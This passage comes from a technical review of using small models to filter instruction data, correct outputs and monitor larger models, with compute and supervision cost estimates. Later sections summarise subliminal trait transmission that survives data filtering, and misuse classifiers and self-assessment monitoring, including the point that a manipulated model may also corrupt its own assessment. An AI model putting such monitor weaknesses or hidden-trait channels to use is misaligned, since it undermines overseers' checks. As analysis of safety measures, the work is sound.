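The model family made more difference, and Chang and colleagues conclude that selections transfer poorly from one architecture to another. Qwen2-7B scored about a point lower with the Llama filter's selection than with the Qwen filters' selections. The Llama filter's selection still beat the full dataset, as well as random selection, which scored 64.7 on the same three tests. For Llama2-7B, the Qwen filters did no better than random selection, which scored 23.6.

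The results for Llama2-70B are the opposite of what this conclusion predicts. Both Qwen filters raised the model's score by 0.5 points, while the filter from its own family left it no better than the untuned model.

The results at 70 billion parameters are weak evidence. Training on the full dataset improved Qwen2-72B by only 0.3 points and Llama2-70B by 0.2, so even a perfect filter might have helped little. The experiment also included no random selection for comparison at that size. It shows that a 0.5B model can choose a tenth of the data without making a 72B target worse, but not that its choices were better than chance.

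SPICE and IFD also rate different examples as useful. Only 3% of the examples SPICE selected were also selected by IFD, compared with the 10% expected from a random selection. One example SPICE selected is an instruction to capitalize the words "hello world". IFD would probably rank this low because the instruction contains nearly the whole response.

### Filters built from the target model

If a filter works better when it resembles the target model, a developer could make one by compressing the target. Ordinary compression isn't ideal for this, because a small model can perform about as well as a larger one and still choose different data. In *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) compressed a small test network and found that its loss stayed fairly stable while its ranking of training examples changed much more.

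The IPROX method replaces each large weight matrix with the product of two smaller ones. It preserves a weight more accurately if the weight's inputs are usually large or the loss is sensitive to its output. It then briefly trains the compressed model to match the target model's gradients and output probabilities.

Chen and colleagues used the resulting filters to select 5% of Dolly, an instruction dataset, for four targets. The table gives the average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and multilingual question answering, with the filter's size in brackets.

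| Target | Target's own selection | Ordinary small model | Smallest IPROX filter | Largest IPROX filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 49.1 | 47.4 (1B) | 47.5 (1.3B) | 49.0 (2.5B) |
| Gemma3-4B | 45.2 | 44.1 (1B) | 45.7 (1.6B) | 47.1 (3B) |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.7 | 63.8 (1.7B) | 64.2 (1.5B) | 65.3 (3.1B) |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.2 | 59.1 (1.5B) | 60.4 (3.3B) | 61.6 (5.8B) |

Filtering with an ordinary small model from the same family scored 0.9 to 2.2 points lower than filtering with the target model itself. IPROX recovered some or all of this loss, and its larger filters did better for every target. But the largest are not much smaller than their targets, with at least three quarters as many parameters. When IPROX's filters were about the same size as the ordinary small model, their advantage over it ranged from 0.2 points for Llama to 0.4 for Qwen3.

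For three of the four targets, the largest IPROX filter chose better data than the target itself. Chen and colleagues point to earlier reports of smaller models finding more generally useful data. If that is right, reproducing the target's ranking has limited value, because better rankings exist. Some of the differences could be due to chance, since most come from a single test, TyDiQA, and the main results don't report variation between runs. The main results also don't include a random selection for comparison, so it's unclear whether the ordinary small models were useful at all.

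### Filters of similar size with different results

Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) compared small filters with random selection in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*. They used LESS to select 500 to 10,000 examples from a pool of about 198,000, then trained Llama2-7B on them. The filter had sample questions for each of five tasks, ranging from 8 for arithmetic word problems to 81 for difficult reasoning problems.

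Selections by SmolLM-135M and SmolLM2-135M, two recent models with 135 million parameters, did at least as well as random ones on all five tasks, and sometimes better than Llama2-7B's selections for itself. Pythia-160M is slightly larger, but on several tasks its selections were no better than random ones. Llama 3.2 3B's selections beat Llama2-7B's own on three of the five tasks.

Size can't explain why Pythia did worse than the two SmolLM models, and family can't either, because all three come from outside the Llama family. Their pre-training probably matters, but the amount of data alone doesn't explain the results. SmolLM2 had trained on 2 trillion tokens and SmolLM on 600 billion, yet SmolLM2 did better only on some tasks and at small budgets. Nayak and colleagues leave the question open.

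They also tested whether examples with higher similarity scores make better training data. They divided the pool into ten groups, from most to least similar to the sample questions, and trained Llama2-7B on 500 examples from each. With LESS, the trained model's loss on the sample questions rose steadily as similarity fell. With RDS+ and an ordinary text-embedding model, there was little or no consistent pattern.

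However, a lower loss didn't always mean better answers. In the most similar group, the examples chosen with the embedding model gave better test results than those chosen with LESS on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher loss. A small filter that reproduces the target's gradients perfectly could therefore choose worse data than a text comparison that takes little compute.

Targeted selection helped most when the budget was small, and random selection often caught up as the budget grew toward 10,000 examples. Nayak and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much the best-matching selection can beat a random one, and this limit falls as the budget grows. But the proof doesn't explain how quickly random selection caught up. The limit's main term is proportional to B^(−1/d), where B is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions in the representation. With the 8,192 dimensions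 that LESS used, that term falls by less than 0.1% between 500 and 10,000 examples.

The results also depended on the data pool. Nayak and colleagues repeated the comparison with a newer pool, Dolci Instruct, and found that RDS+ and the embedding model matched or beat LESS on the test scores. In some cases, even the best methods failed to improve on the untuned model.

GPT-2 remains in use as a filter. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes GRADFILTERING, which fine-tunes several sets of adapters on GPT-2 and records each example's gradients. The score combines how much an example's gradient shrinks during training with how much it still varies in the later passes. Models tuned on the 5% to 15% of Alpaca or Alpaca-GPT4 selected this way matched or beat models tuned on random or Superfiltering selections in most comparisons by a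 language-model judge, and a small human study gave similar results. This suggests that GPT-2 can provide a better signal than IFD. But the targets were again Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B, so the result does not show whether the method works across a wider capability gap.

### Small training runs as guides to whole datasets

Developers also use small models to choose between entire pre-training datasets. They train a small model on each candidate, then train the large model on the dataset that gave the best result. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this method on 23 versions of pre-training data, using more than 20,000 training runs and models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters. They tuned the larger models' training settings separately for each dataset, as a developer would.

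At the usual learning rates, the small and large models' rankings of the datasets had a correlation below 0.75. Changing the learning rate could also change the ranking for a single model. A 125-million-parameter GPT-2 did better on one web dataset at a lower learning rate, but at a slightly higher one it did better on a version with more of the repeated text removed.

Wang and colleagues explain this with an approximation for a single training step. The change in the loss on held-out text is

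change ≈ −η × (gradient alignment) + (η²/2) × (curvature)

Gradient alignment is the dot product from the previous formula, now between the training data and the held-out text. Curvature measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes along the step. Suppose dataset A has an alignment of 3 and a curvature of 40, while dataset B has 2 and 10. With a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.028 and B by 0.0195, so A looks better. With a rate of 0.1, A lowers it by 0.10 and B by 0.15, so B looks better.

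The fix is to train the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the alignment term dominates. At learning rates below 0.0001, the correlation with the larger model's ranking rose above 0.92 for all three types of small model. The small models don't learn much at such low rates, but they rank the datasets more reliably.

This gives some indirect support to gradient-based filters, which rely on the same alignment term. If alignment is generally similar in small and large models, a small model's gradients could be a reasonable guide to a large model's. But each of Wang's datasets contains a huge number of examples, so the quirks of individual examples average out. A filter has to rank individual examples, and a developer who keeps only the top 5% depends on the ranking being accurate at its extreme end. The largest models tested also had only 1 billion parameters,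 and instruction tuning starts from a trained model rather than random weights.

Wang's warning about fixed settings may apply more directly. Chang and colleagues trained every model for three passes over its data with the same learning-rate schedule, so the model trained on the full dataset took about ten times as many steps as the one trained on 10%. Tuning the settings for each selection might have changed which one performed best. The same doubt applies to any comparison of filters that uses a single set of training settings.

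The choice of measurement also matters. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a mathematics test was noisy and tended to fall with more training, while 13B and 32B models steadily improved. Measuring how well small models predicted a frontier model's written reasoning worked much better, though part of the useful signal then came from a much stronger model, as with Aligner's corrections. With that measure, models of under 100 million parameters ranked 80.8% of pairs of pre-training datasets in the same order as a 1.2B model.

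### Probing the target itself

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data-DPO* that a developer should measure the target model's own response to the data. Their method trains the target model for one step on a batch of 1,024 examples, records how much the loss on each example falls, and restores the original weights. After 16 such rounds, it trains a small scoring model to predict which of two examples would show the larger drop in loss. It then selects examples by adding this score to a quality rating from another model and a bonus for differing from the examples already chosen.

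Sun and colleagues tested the method on models that process images and text. They scored each result as a percentage of what the target achieved with the full dataset. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on Vision-Flan, an instruction dataset.

| Method | 5% of the data | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 93.0 | 95.3 | 93.8 |
| Data-DPO, probing a lightly tuned copy | 93.2 | 97.8 | 101.7 |
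| Data-DPO, probing the target | 100.8 | 102.6 | 102.7 |

The lightly tuned copy was the same size as the target and had trained on a random 5% of the data. Sun and colleagues call it a proxy model and conclude that proxies can give misleading signals. That would be a serious problem for LESS and IPROX, which also tune a model briefly before computing gradients. But the experiment doesn't test small filters, and a smaller model without that tuning might do better or worse.

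Selecting only by the target's predicted response also did surprisingly poorly, scoring 92.3 at 10%, below random selection. Sun and colleagues explain that this rule favors examples the model learns quickly, which tend to be easy and similar to one another. Mekala and colleagues, by contrast, had prioritized examples that a model learned slowly.

Quality ratings and variety together gave 100.2 without any probing, and adding the target's signal raised this to 102.6. The quality ratings came from a 4-billion-parameter model, so a small model still contributed much of the improvement.

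### Traits that a filter may miss

The experiments in this section mostly measured knowledge, reasoning, code and answer quality, so they offer little evidence on whether filtering removes unwanted traits. Truthfulness is a partial exception. Llama2-7B scored 43.5 on TruthfulQA when Chang and colleagues tuned it on the full dataset, and between 39.3 and 40.8 when they used 10% of it, depending on the selection method. None of the filters prevented the drop, which probably came from using less data, since random selection scored 40.0.

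Some traits may be invisible in the text of any single example. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues had a model with a preference for owls write sequences of numbers. They then trained another copy of the same base model on those numbers, and it came to prefer owls too, even after filtering had removed any reference to the trait. They didn't see this effect when the two models came from different base models.

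This would be a difficult case for a small filter model. An IFD score has no obvious connection to a hidden preference. A gradient-based filter might detect one if the developer had examples of the unwanted behavior for comparison. But if the signal works only between models with the same base, a small model with a different base would probably not respond to it. A developer who trains on a model's outputs would be safer testing the tuned target model for the trait than relying on a filter to remove it.

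### Which properties predict transfer

The selection budget is the most consistent predictor of how much the choice of filter matters. In Nayak's experiments, the advantage over random selection mostly shrank as the budget grew. In Sun's, replacing the target with the lightly tuned copy reduced performance by 7.6 points at 5% of the data but only 1.0 at 15%. A developer who keeps a large share of the data can therefore use a filter that takes little compute, or no filter, with less risk. RDS+ is an exception because it still beat random selection with very large budgets.

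Model family is a reasonable first criterion for choosing a filter, because among targets with 7 billion parameters, the Qwen model did best with a Qwen filter and the Llama model with a Llama filter. The Qwen filters also did slightly better than the Llama filter for Qwen2-72B, but they did better for Llama2-70B too, and the SmolLM models worked well for Llama2-7B. The filter's pre-training may matter more than its family, although the evidence is mainly the contrast between Pythia and SmolLM, and nobody has identified what made the difference.

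A filter's parameter count is the least useful guide to how well it will work. Larger filters did better among those compressed from the same target, but a 14-fold increase in size within the Qwen2 family gained almost nothing. The evidence covers models only up to Qwen2-72B, released in 2024. For a much more capable target, the best available test is to compare a copy trained on a small selection from the filter with one trained on a random selection of the same size.

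## What is saved in compute and supervision, and what developers report using

A developer who tests a filter against random selection has to train the target model twice, which uses up some of the compute the filter saved. Published figures for the resources small models use often cover training but leave out such extras as the compute for serving corrected answers and the work of the people and models that supplied the corrections.

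### What Aligner's cost figures count

Ji and colleagues report that aligning a 70-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimization (DPO) takes 11.25 times the resources of training Aligner-7B, and aligning it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes 22.5 times. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the ratios are 1.125 and 2.25. They describe this as a comparison of training parameters and assume that all four models in RLHF are the same size.

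Aligner's figures fit a rule that counts a frozen model as one eighth of a model in training. DPO trains one model and keeps one frozen, for a total of 1.125, while RLHF trains two and keeps two frozen, for a total of 2.25. If the model is ten times as large as the corrector, both totals are ten times as high. Srivastava and Aggarwal's memory estimates give nearly the same ratios. At 70 billion parameters, DPO needs about 1.4 terabytes and RLHF 2.8, while fine-tuning a 7B corrector needs 126 gigabytes, so the ratios are 11.1 and 22.2. Aligner's figures are therefore best read as a comparison of memory during training, which excludes the resources needed to serve answers.

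They also hold only if training updates every weight. With adapters, DPO on the 70B model needs about 140 gigabytes for the frozen weights and a little more for the adapters. It doesn't need a second copy of the starting model, because switching the adapters off recovers it. That total is close to the 126 gigabytes needed to train the corrector in full. Training the corrector with adapters too would restore the tenfold ratio, but adapters already let the large model fit on a few chips.

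### When the saving runs out

By a common estimate, which *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* also uses, a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to process a token and 6N to train on one. Suppose a developer has 50,000 training items of 1,000 tokens each, or 50 million tokens, and makes one pass over them. DPO on a 70B upstream model also has to run the frozen copy, so it takes 8N operations per token:

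8 × 70 billion × 50 million = 2.8 × 10¹⁹

Training a 7B corrector takes

6 × 7 billion × 50 million = 2.1 × 10¹⁸

The corrector saves 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, more than 90% of the compute DPO uses. But if answers are 500 tokens long, the corrector has to read 500 tokens and write about 500 for every question, which takes 2 × 7 billion × 1,000 = 1.4 × 10¹³ operations. This extra compute cancels the saving after about 1.9 million answers, which would take a service six months at 10,000 answers a day or two days at a million a day.

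| Version of the example | Answers before the saving is spent |
|---|---|
| As above | 1.9 million |
| Three passes over the data, as in Ji's experiments | 5.5 million |
| 2B corrector | 6.9 million |
| 13B corrector | 0.9 million |
| Supervised fine-tuning of the 70B model instead of DPO | 1.4 million |

Using one corrector for many upstream models barely changes how long the compute saving lasts. The corrector adds about 20% to the 7 × 10¹³ operations the 70B model needs to write a 500-token answer. Even if training the corrector took no compute, running it would use up the saving for each upstream model after 2.0 million answers. A developer does save again with each new upstream model, provided the old corrector still improves it.

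The amounts of compute are also small by current standards. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, DPO takes 19 chip-hours per pass and the corrector takes 1.5. Over three passes, the corrector saves 54 chip-hours, or about $160 at $3 an hour. Memory is a bigger obstacle. Full training with DPO would need at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each, while the corrector would fit on two. So the corrector mainly helps people who can't get 18 chips at once.

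### Delay, and models that users can't train

Ji and colleagues found that Aligner takes about as long to run as a Llama 2 chat model of the same size, and they consider the extra time tolerable. However, the corrector can't start until the upstream model finishes. If the upstream model writes 50 tokens per second, the user waits ten seconds for a 500-token answer before seeing the first corrected word. Lou and colleagues found that the delay before the first token was ten times as long for Aligner as for Stream Aligner, which can show each sentence as soon as it is ready. Stream Aligner also took 20% less time per token, but it still requires running two models.

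Ji and colleagues suggest that a small model with a corrector could replace a larger model. Llama2-7B-Chat with Aligner-7B did better than Llama2-13B-Chat but used more compute. By the estimate above, the pair needs 2.1 × 10¹³ operations for a 500-token answer, while the 13B model alone needs 1.3 × 10¹³. Llama2-13B-Chat with Aligner-13B did slightly worse than Llama2-70B-Chat but needs only 3.9 × 10¹³ operations, compared with 7 × 10¹³ for the 70B model.

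The break-even calculation doesn't apply to a closed model, because users can't train it. A corrector then only adds compute, which may be worthwhile if the answers improve enough. The most obvious alternative is to ask the closed model to revise its own answer. If that model has 70 billion parameters, rereading and rewriting the answer takes ten times as many operations as it would with the 7B corrector. But the user avoids training and running a second model, and GPT-4's self-critique improved its helpfulness more than Aligner-7B did.

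### The cost of filtering

A filter model adds nothing to the cost of serving answers, because its work ends before the target model's training begins. Li and colleagues timed four ways of scoring the Alpaca dataset for Superfiltering:

| Source of the scores | Minutes |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8 |
| ChatGPT | 120 |
| Llama2-7B, the target model | 161 |
| A separate reward model | 1,400 |

These times depend on more than model size. The ChatGPT figure depends largely on how many requests OpenAI allowed per minute. The reward model was a version of DeBERTa-v3-large, which is far smaller than Llama2-7B, so its size can't explain why it took almost nine times as long. GPT-2 also has the practical advantage of running on a consumer graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory.

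For a dataset as small as Alpaca, the 153 minutes saved by using GPT-2 may not matter much, since Llama2-7B's own scores selected better data. The time saved matters more for large datasets. At the same speeds, GPT-2 would take about 15 hours to score 5.8 million examples, while Llama2-7B would take more than 12 days.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues give a simple test of whether filtering saves compute in *When Data Selection Pays for Itself* (2026). If α is the share of the full training run that remains after filtering, and ρ is the cost of filtering divided by the cost of that full run, filtering saves compute when

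ρ < 1 − α

If Llama2-7B scores its own data and then trains on 5% of it for three passes, the total compute is at most 27% of what full training takes. Scoring requires reading each response with and without its instruction, which takes at most 4N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters. Three passes of full training take 18N, so scoring adds at most 22% to the 5% used for training. If GPT-2 scores the data instead, the total is about 5.4%.

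A random 5% also passes this test, and selecting it takes no compute. Luo and colleagues point out that the inequality compares compute, not the quality of the trained models. To find out whether filtering is worthwhile, a developer has to give every method the same total compute budget, so that a method that uses more for scoring has less left for training.

### When selection repays its cost

*Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (Yin and Rush, 2024) made this comparison with more than 600 training runs on Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. It selected between 2.5% and 100% of about 100 million tokens of instruction data and tested the models on knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. BM25, the method that uses the least compute, selects examples that share words with sample questions from the target task. The others score examples with a small text-embedding model, with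 a 7B model's perplexity, or by comparing gradients from a 7B model (LESS). The last two columns below compare the compute used for scoring with that of one training pass over all the data, using the 6N estimate.

| Method | Operations to score the data | Share of a 7B training pass | Share of a 70B training pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1 × 10⁸ | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Text embeddings | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1% | 0.1% |
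| Perplexity | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 36% | 4% |
| LESS | 8.3 × 10¹⁸ | 197% | 20% |

Yin and Rush found that LESS selected the best data when they counted only training compute, but that BM25 and text embeddings were better choices for 7B and 13B targets once they included the compute used for selection. LESS used about twice as much compute as training a 7B model on all the data, so its better selections couldn't make up the difference. For the 70B target, perplexity and LESS became worthwhile once more than 5% of the data was selected.

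To estimate where the balance shifts, Yin and Rush fitted each method's results to a curve:

score = P₀ + (P_max − P₀) × (1 − exp(−λ × C(k)/C(all)))

P₀ is the untuned model's score, and P_max is its score after training on all the data. C(k) is the compute needed to select and train on k examples, C(all) is the total compute for the whole dataset, and λ measures how quickly a method's score improves with compute. The curves suggest that selecting data by perplexity becomes worth the compute when the target model is about 5 times as large as the filter, and selecting by gradients when it is about 10 times as large. For a 7B filter, those targets would have 35 and 70 billion parameters.

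These ratios are rough guides. Yin and Rush tested no model near 35 billion parameters, and they trained for only one pass. With three passes, selection would use a third as much compute relative to training, so it would probably be worthwhile at smaller ratios. The curve also assumes that every method ends at the same score, although they allowed some variation when fitting it. It therefore can't easily account for a selected subset that beats the full dataset, a result Superfiltering reported.

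Both target models in Superfiltering were more than 50 times as large as GPT-2, far above either ratio. However, the ratios come from selections made by a 7B filter. A smaller filter scores data with less compute, but that helps only if its selections are still better than random ones.

LESS computes gradients for the training data once and can reuse them for many target tasks. When Yin and Rush divided the compute among 10 tasks, LESS with a 7B filter matched the most efficient methods, and at 20 tasks it beat them.

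The size of the selection also matters, because the compute needed for scoring depends on the size of the pool, while the compute needed for training depends on how much of it the developer keeps. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, RDS+ justified its extra compute over random selection only when it selected about 326,000 or more of 5.8 million examples. If examples are of similar length, scoring that pool takes nearly 100 times as many operations as two training passes over 10,000 examples, but only three times as many as two passes over 326,000. Smaller models also made good selections for RDS+, even when they came from a different family, so a developer could use one to reduce the compute needed for scoring.

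Using more compute for scoring can make the result worse. In the same experiments, models trained on 10,000 examples chosen by IFD averaged 38.7 when the pool had 200,000 examples and 35.8 when it had 5.8 million. Models trained on random selections scored about 41 in both cases.

Selection methods differ widely in how much compute they need. *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (Zhang, Wang and Li, 2026) notes that the scores needing the least compute take a single run of a model over each example, while LESS also needs a gradient for each one. *TRIM* (2025) timed several methods on 270,000 examples. Most needed 1.4 hours of preliminary training, but S2L needed 28 because it tracks each example's loss while a model trains on the full dataset. The learning-percentage method of Mekala and colleagues has a similar requirement, though using a small model as the filter reduces the compute.

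*Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) describes a method that selects data with 69% less compute than LESS. In its tests on one dataset of worked reasoning, though, the untuned Llama-3.2-3B scored higher on MMLU (56.2) and on a set of hard reasoning tasks (48.6) than after training on any of the selections. Skipping that training would therefore have saved compute and given better results on those two tasks.

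The results are better for pre-training, where runs are long enough to make up for the compute used for selection. Luo and colleagues cite MATES, which updates its choice of data during training. For a 1-billion-parameter model, it needed 43% of the operations, including those for selection, to match the performance of a run on randomly chosen data. They also cite D4, which removes near-duplicates and then picks varied documents. Its preparation took 888 GPU-hours and saved about 4,300 GPU-hours of training.

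The best training data may depend on the compute budget. In *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection*, Wan, Zhang and Jin (2025) trained a small network to learn a curve that was a straight line with ripples. The network did better with data showing only the straight line when compute was limited, but with data that included the ripples when it had more compute. This is a toy example, but it suggests that a selection that works for a short training run may not suit a long one.

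### Counting the supervision

Aligner saves compute but doesn't reduce the number of labels a developer needs for a single model. Its 50,000 corrections can also serve as preference pairs for DPO, which is how Ji and colleagues used them when comparing Aligner with direct training. Developers save supervision by reusing the corrector, which can work with a new upstream model without collecting new corrections.

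Human annotators wrote roughly 13,500 of the corrections, each in two steps. Ji and colleagues employed 28 full-time annotators at $8.02 to $9.07 an hour. The $160 of compute saved in the earlier example would pay one of them for about 19 hours. Unless the corrections already exist, producing them will probably cost far more than the training compute saved.

GPT-4 and Llama2-70B-Chat supplied roughly 25,000 more. A developer has to pay for these too, either as requests to a commercial model or as compute. Stream Aligner relied more heavily on large models, which wrote the corrected sentences for its 22,495 training questions on helpfulness and harmlessness and 3,504 on mathematics. This reduces human labor but leaves the corrector dependent on stronger models that someone else has already aligned.

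Steering also requires supervision. The small model's log-ratio signal is useful only after tuning, which takes the same kinds of demonstrations or preferences as tuning a large model.

Superfiltering needs no new labels, since GPT-2 scores existing responses. But OpenAI's models wrote the responses in Alpaca and Alpaca-GPT4, so the data already contained supervision. Methods such as LESS and RDS+ need tens or hundreds of sample questions with answers, though these don't have to come from the tasks that the developer will test. RDS+ averaged 50.4 with general questions from Arena-Hard and 50.9 with samples from the test tasks.

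Testing also requires labels. Li and colleagues had three people each judge 100 pairs of answers in each of two comparisons, for a total of 600 judgments. A corrector close to its break-even point may need many more. The imaginary corrector from earlier fixes 40% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. If the upstream model is right 95% of the time, this corrector lowers accuracy by 2.75 points, and it takes about 350 questions with known answers for that loss to be two standard errors from zero. If the upstream model is right 90% of the time, the loss is only 0.5 points, and the same test takes about 13,600 questions. A developer may therefore spend more on testing whether a corrector still helps than on training it.

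### What developers report using

Recent public reports describe small or separate models mostly as additions to a directly trained model. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 already described this arrangement. Small classifiers scored web pages for quality before pre-training, and Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, could screen prompts and answers. Meta still trained Llama 3 directly with supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

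The Allen Institute for AI publishes its instruction-tuning data, so the evidence about its models is unusually detailed. People curated the mixture for its Tülu 2 models. Its Tülu 3 models were trained on 939,000 examples, far more than the few thousand in the Superfiltering experiments. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* compared ways of selecting the same number of examples to train Llama 3.1 8B. The model scored 76.1 with examples selected by RDS+, about 74.7 with randomly selected examples, and 73.3 with the official Tülu 3 mixture, so half of the improvement over the official mixture didn't require a filter model.

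Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes classifiers that guard against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the model while it works to reduce false alarms. It also tested the model as an agent without these additional safeguards, in one case using a variant with reduced safety training. The classifiers therefore supplement the model's own safety training. Without the safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests in security tasks less often than the other models tested, so the safeguards still matter.

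A weaker model can also answer in place of a stronger one instead of correcting it. When classifiers for Claude Fable 5 detect a question about certain sensitive subjects, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, which is less capable and so can give less help to someone with bad intentions. Toohey (2026), in *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you*, reports that this rerouting happens in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes affects harmless requests.

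A large model can also do the monitoring itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic asks Claude to assess each conversation after it responds. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

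The usual argument that a small monitor saves compute is weaker when the large model can assess its own conversations. The system has already stored the model's intermediate results for the conversation, so the model only has to process a short instruction and write a few tokens. If the assessment adds 100 tokens to a 2,000-token conversation, a 70B model needs 1.4 × 10¹³ operations for it, while a separate 7B model needs 2.8 × 10¹³ to process the conversation alone. The assessments should also improve as the large model does, while a fixed small monitor becomes less capable relative to it.

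However, a user who has manipulated the model into giving a harmful answer may have affected its assessment too. A false-positive rate of 1% is also high when harmful conversations are rare. If the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 of every million conversations, self-assessment would flag 780 of those and about 10,000 others. Anthropic uses self-assessment as one layer among several, and reports that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

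Anthropic still seems to collect human feedback on a very large scale. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's classifiers for biological weapons were off during 133 million exchanges with contractors. The lapse also shows that a separate safety model gives no protection wherever someone forgets to connect it.

Outsiders can't tell from public reports how common these arrangements are. The recent evidence on screening and routing here comes from one company, and OpenAI, Google and Chinese developers may combine their models differently. Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers automated monitoring and blocking classifiers for the company's internal use of its models, but also has a section on the scope of its redactions. A separate classifier isn't necessarily small, and outsiders can't calculate what it saves without knowing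 its size and running cost.
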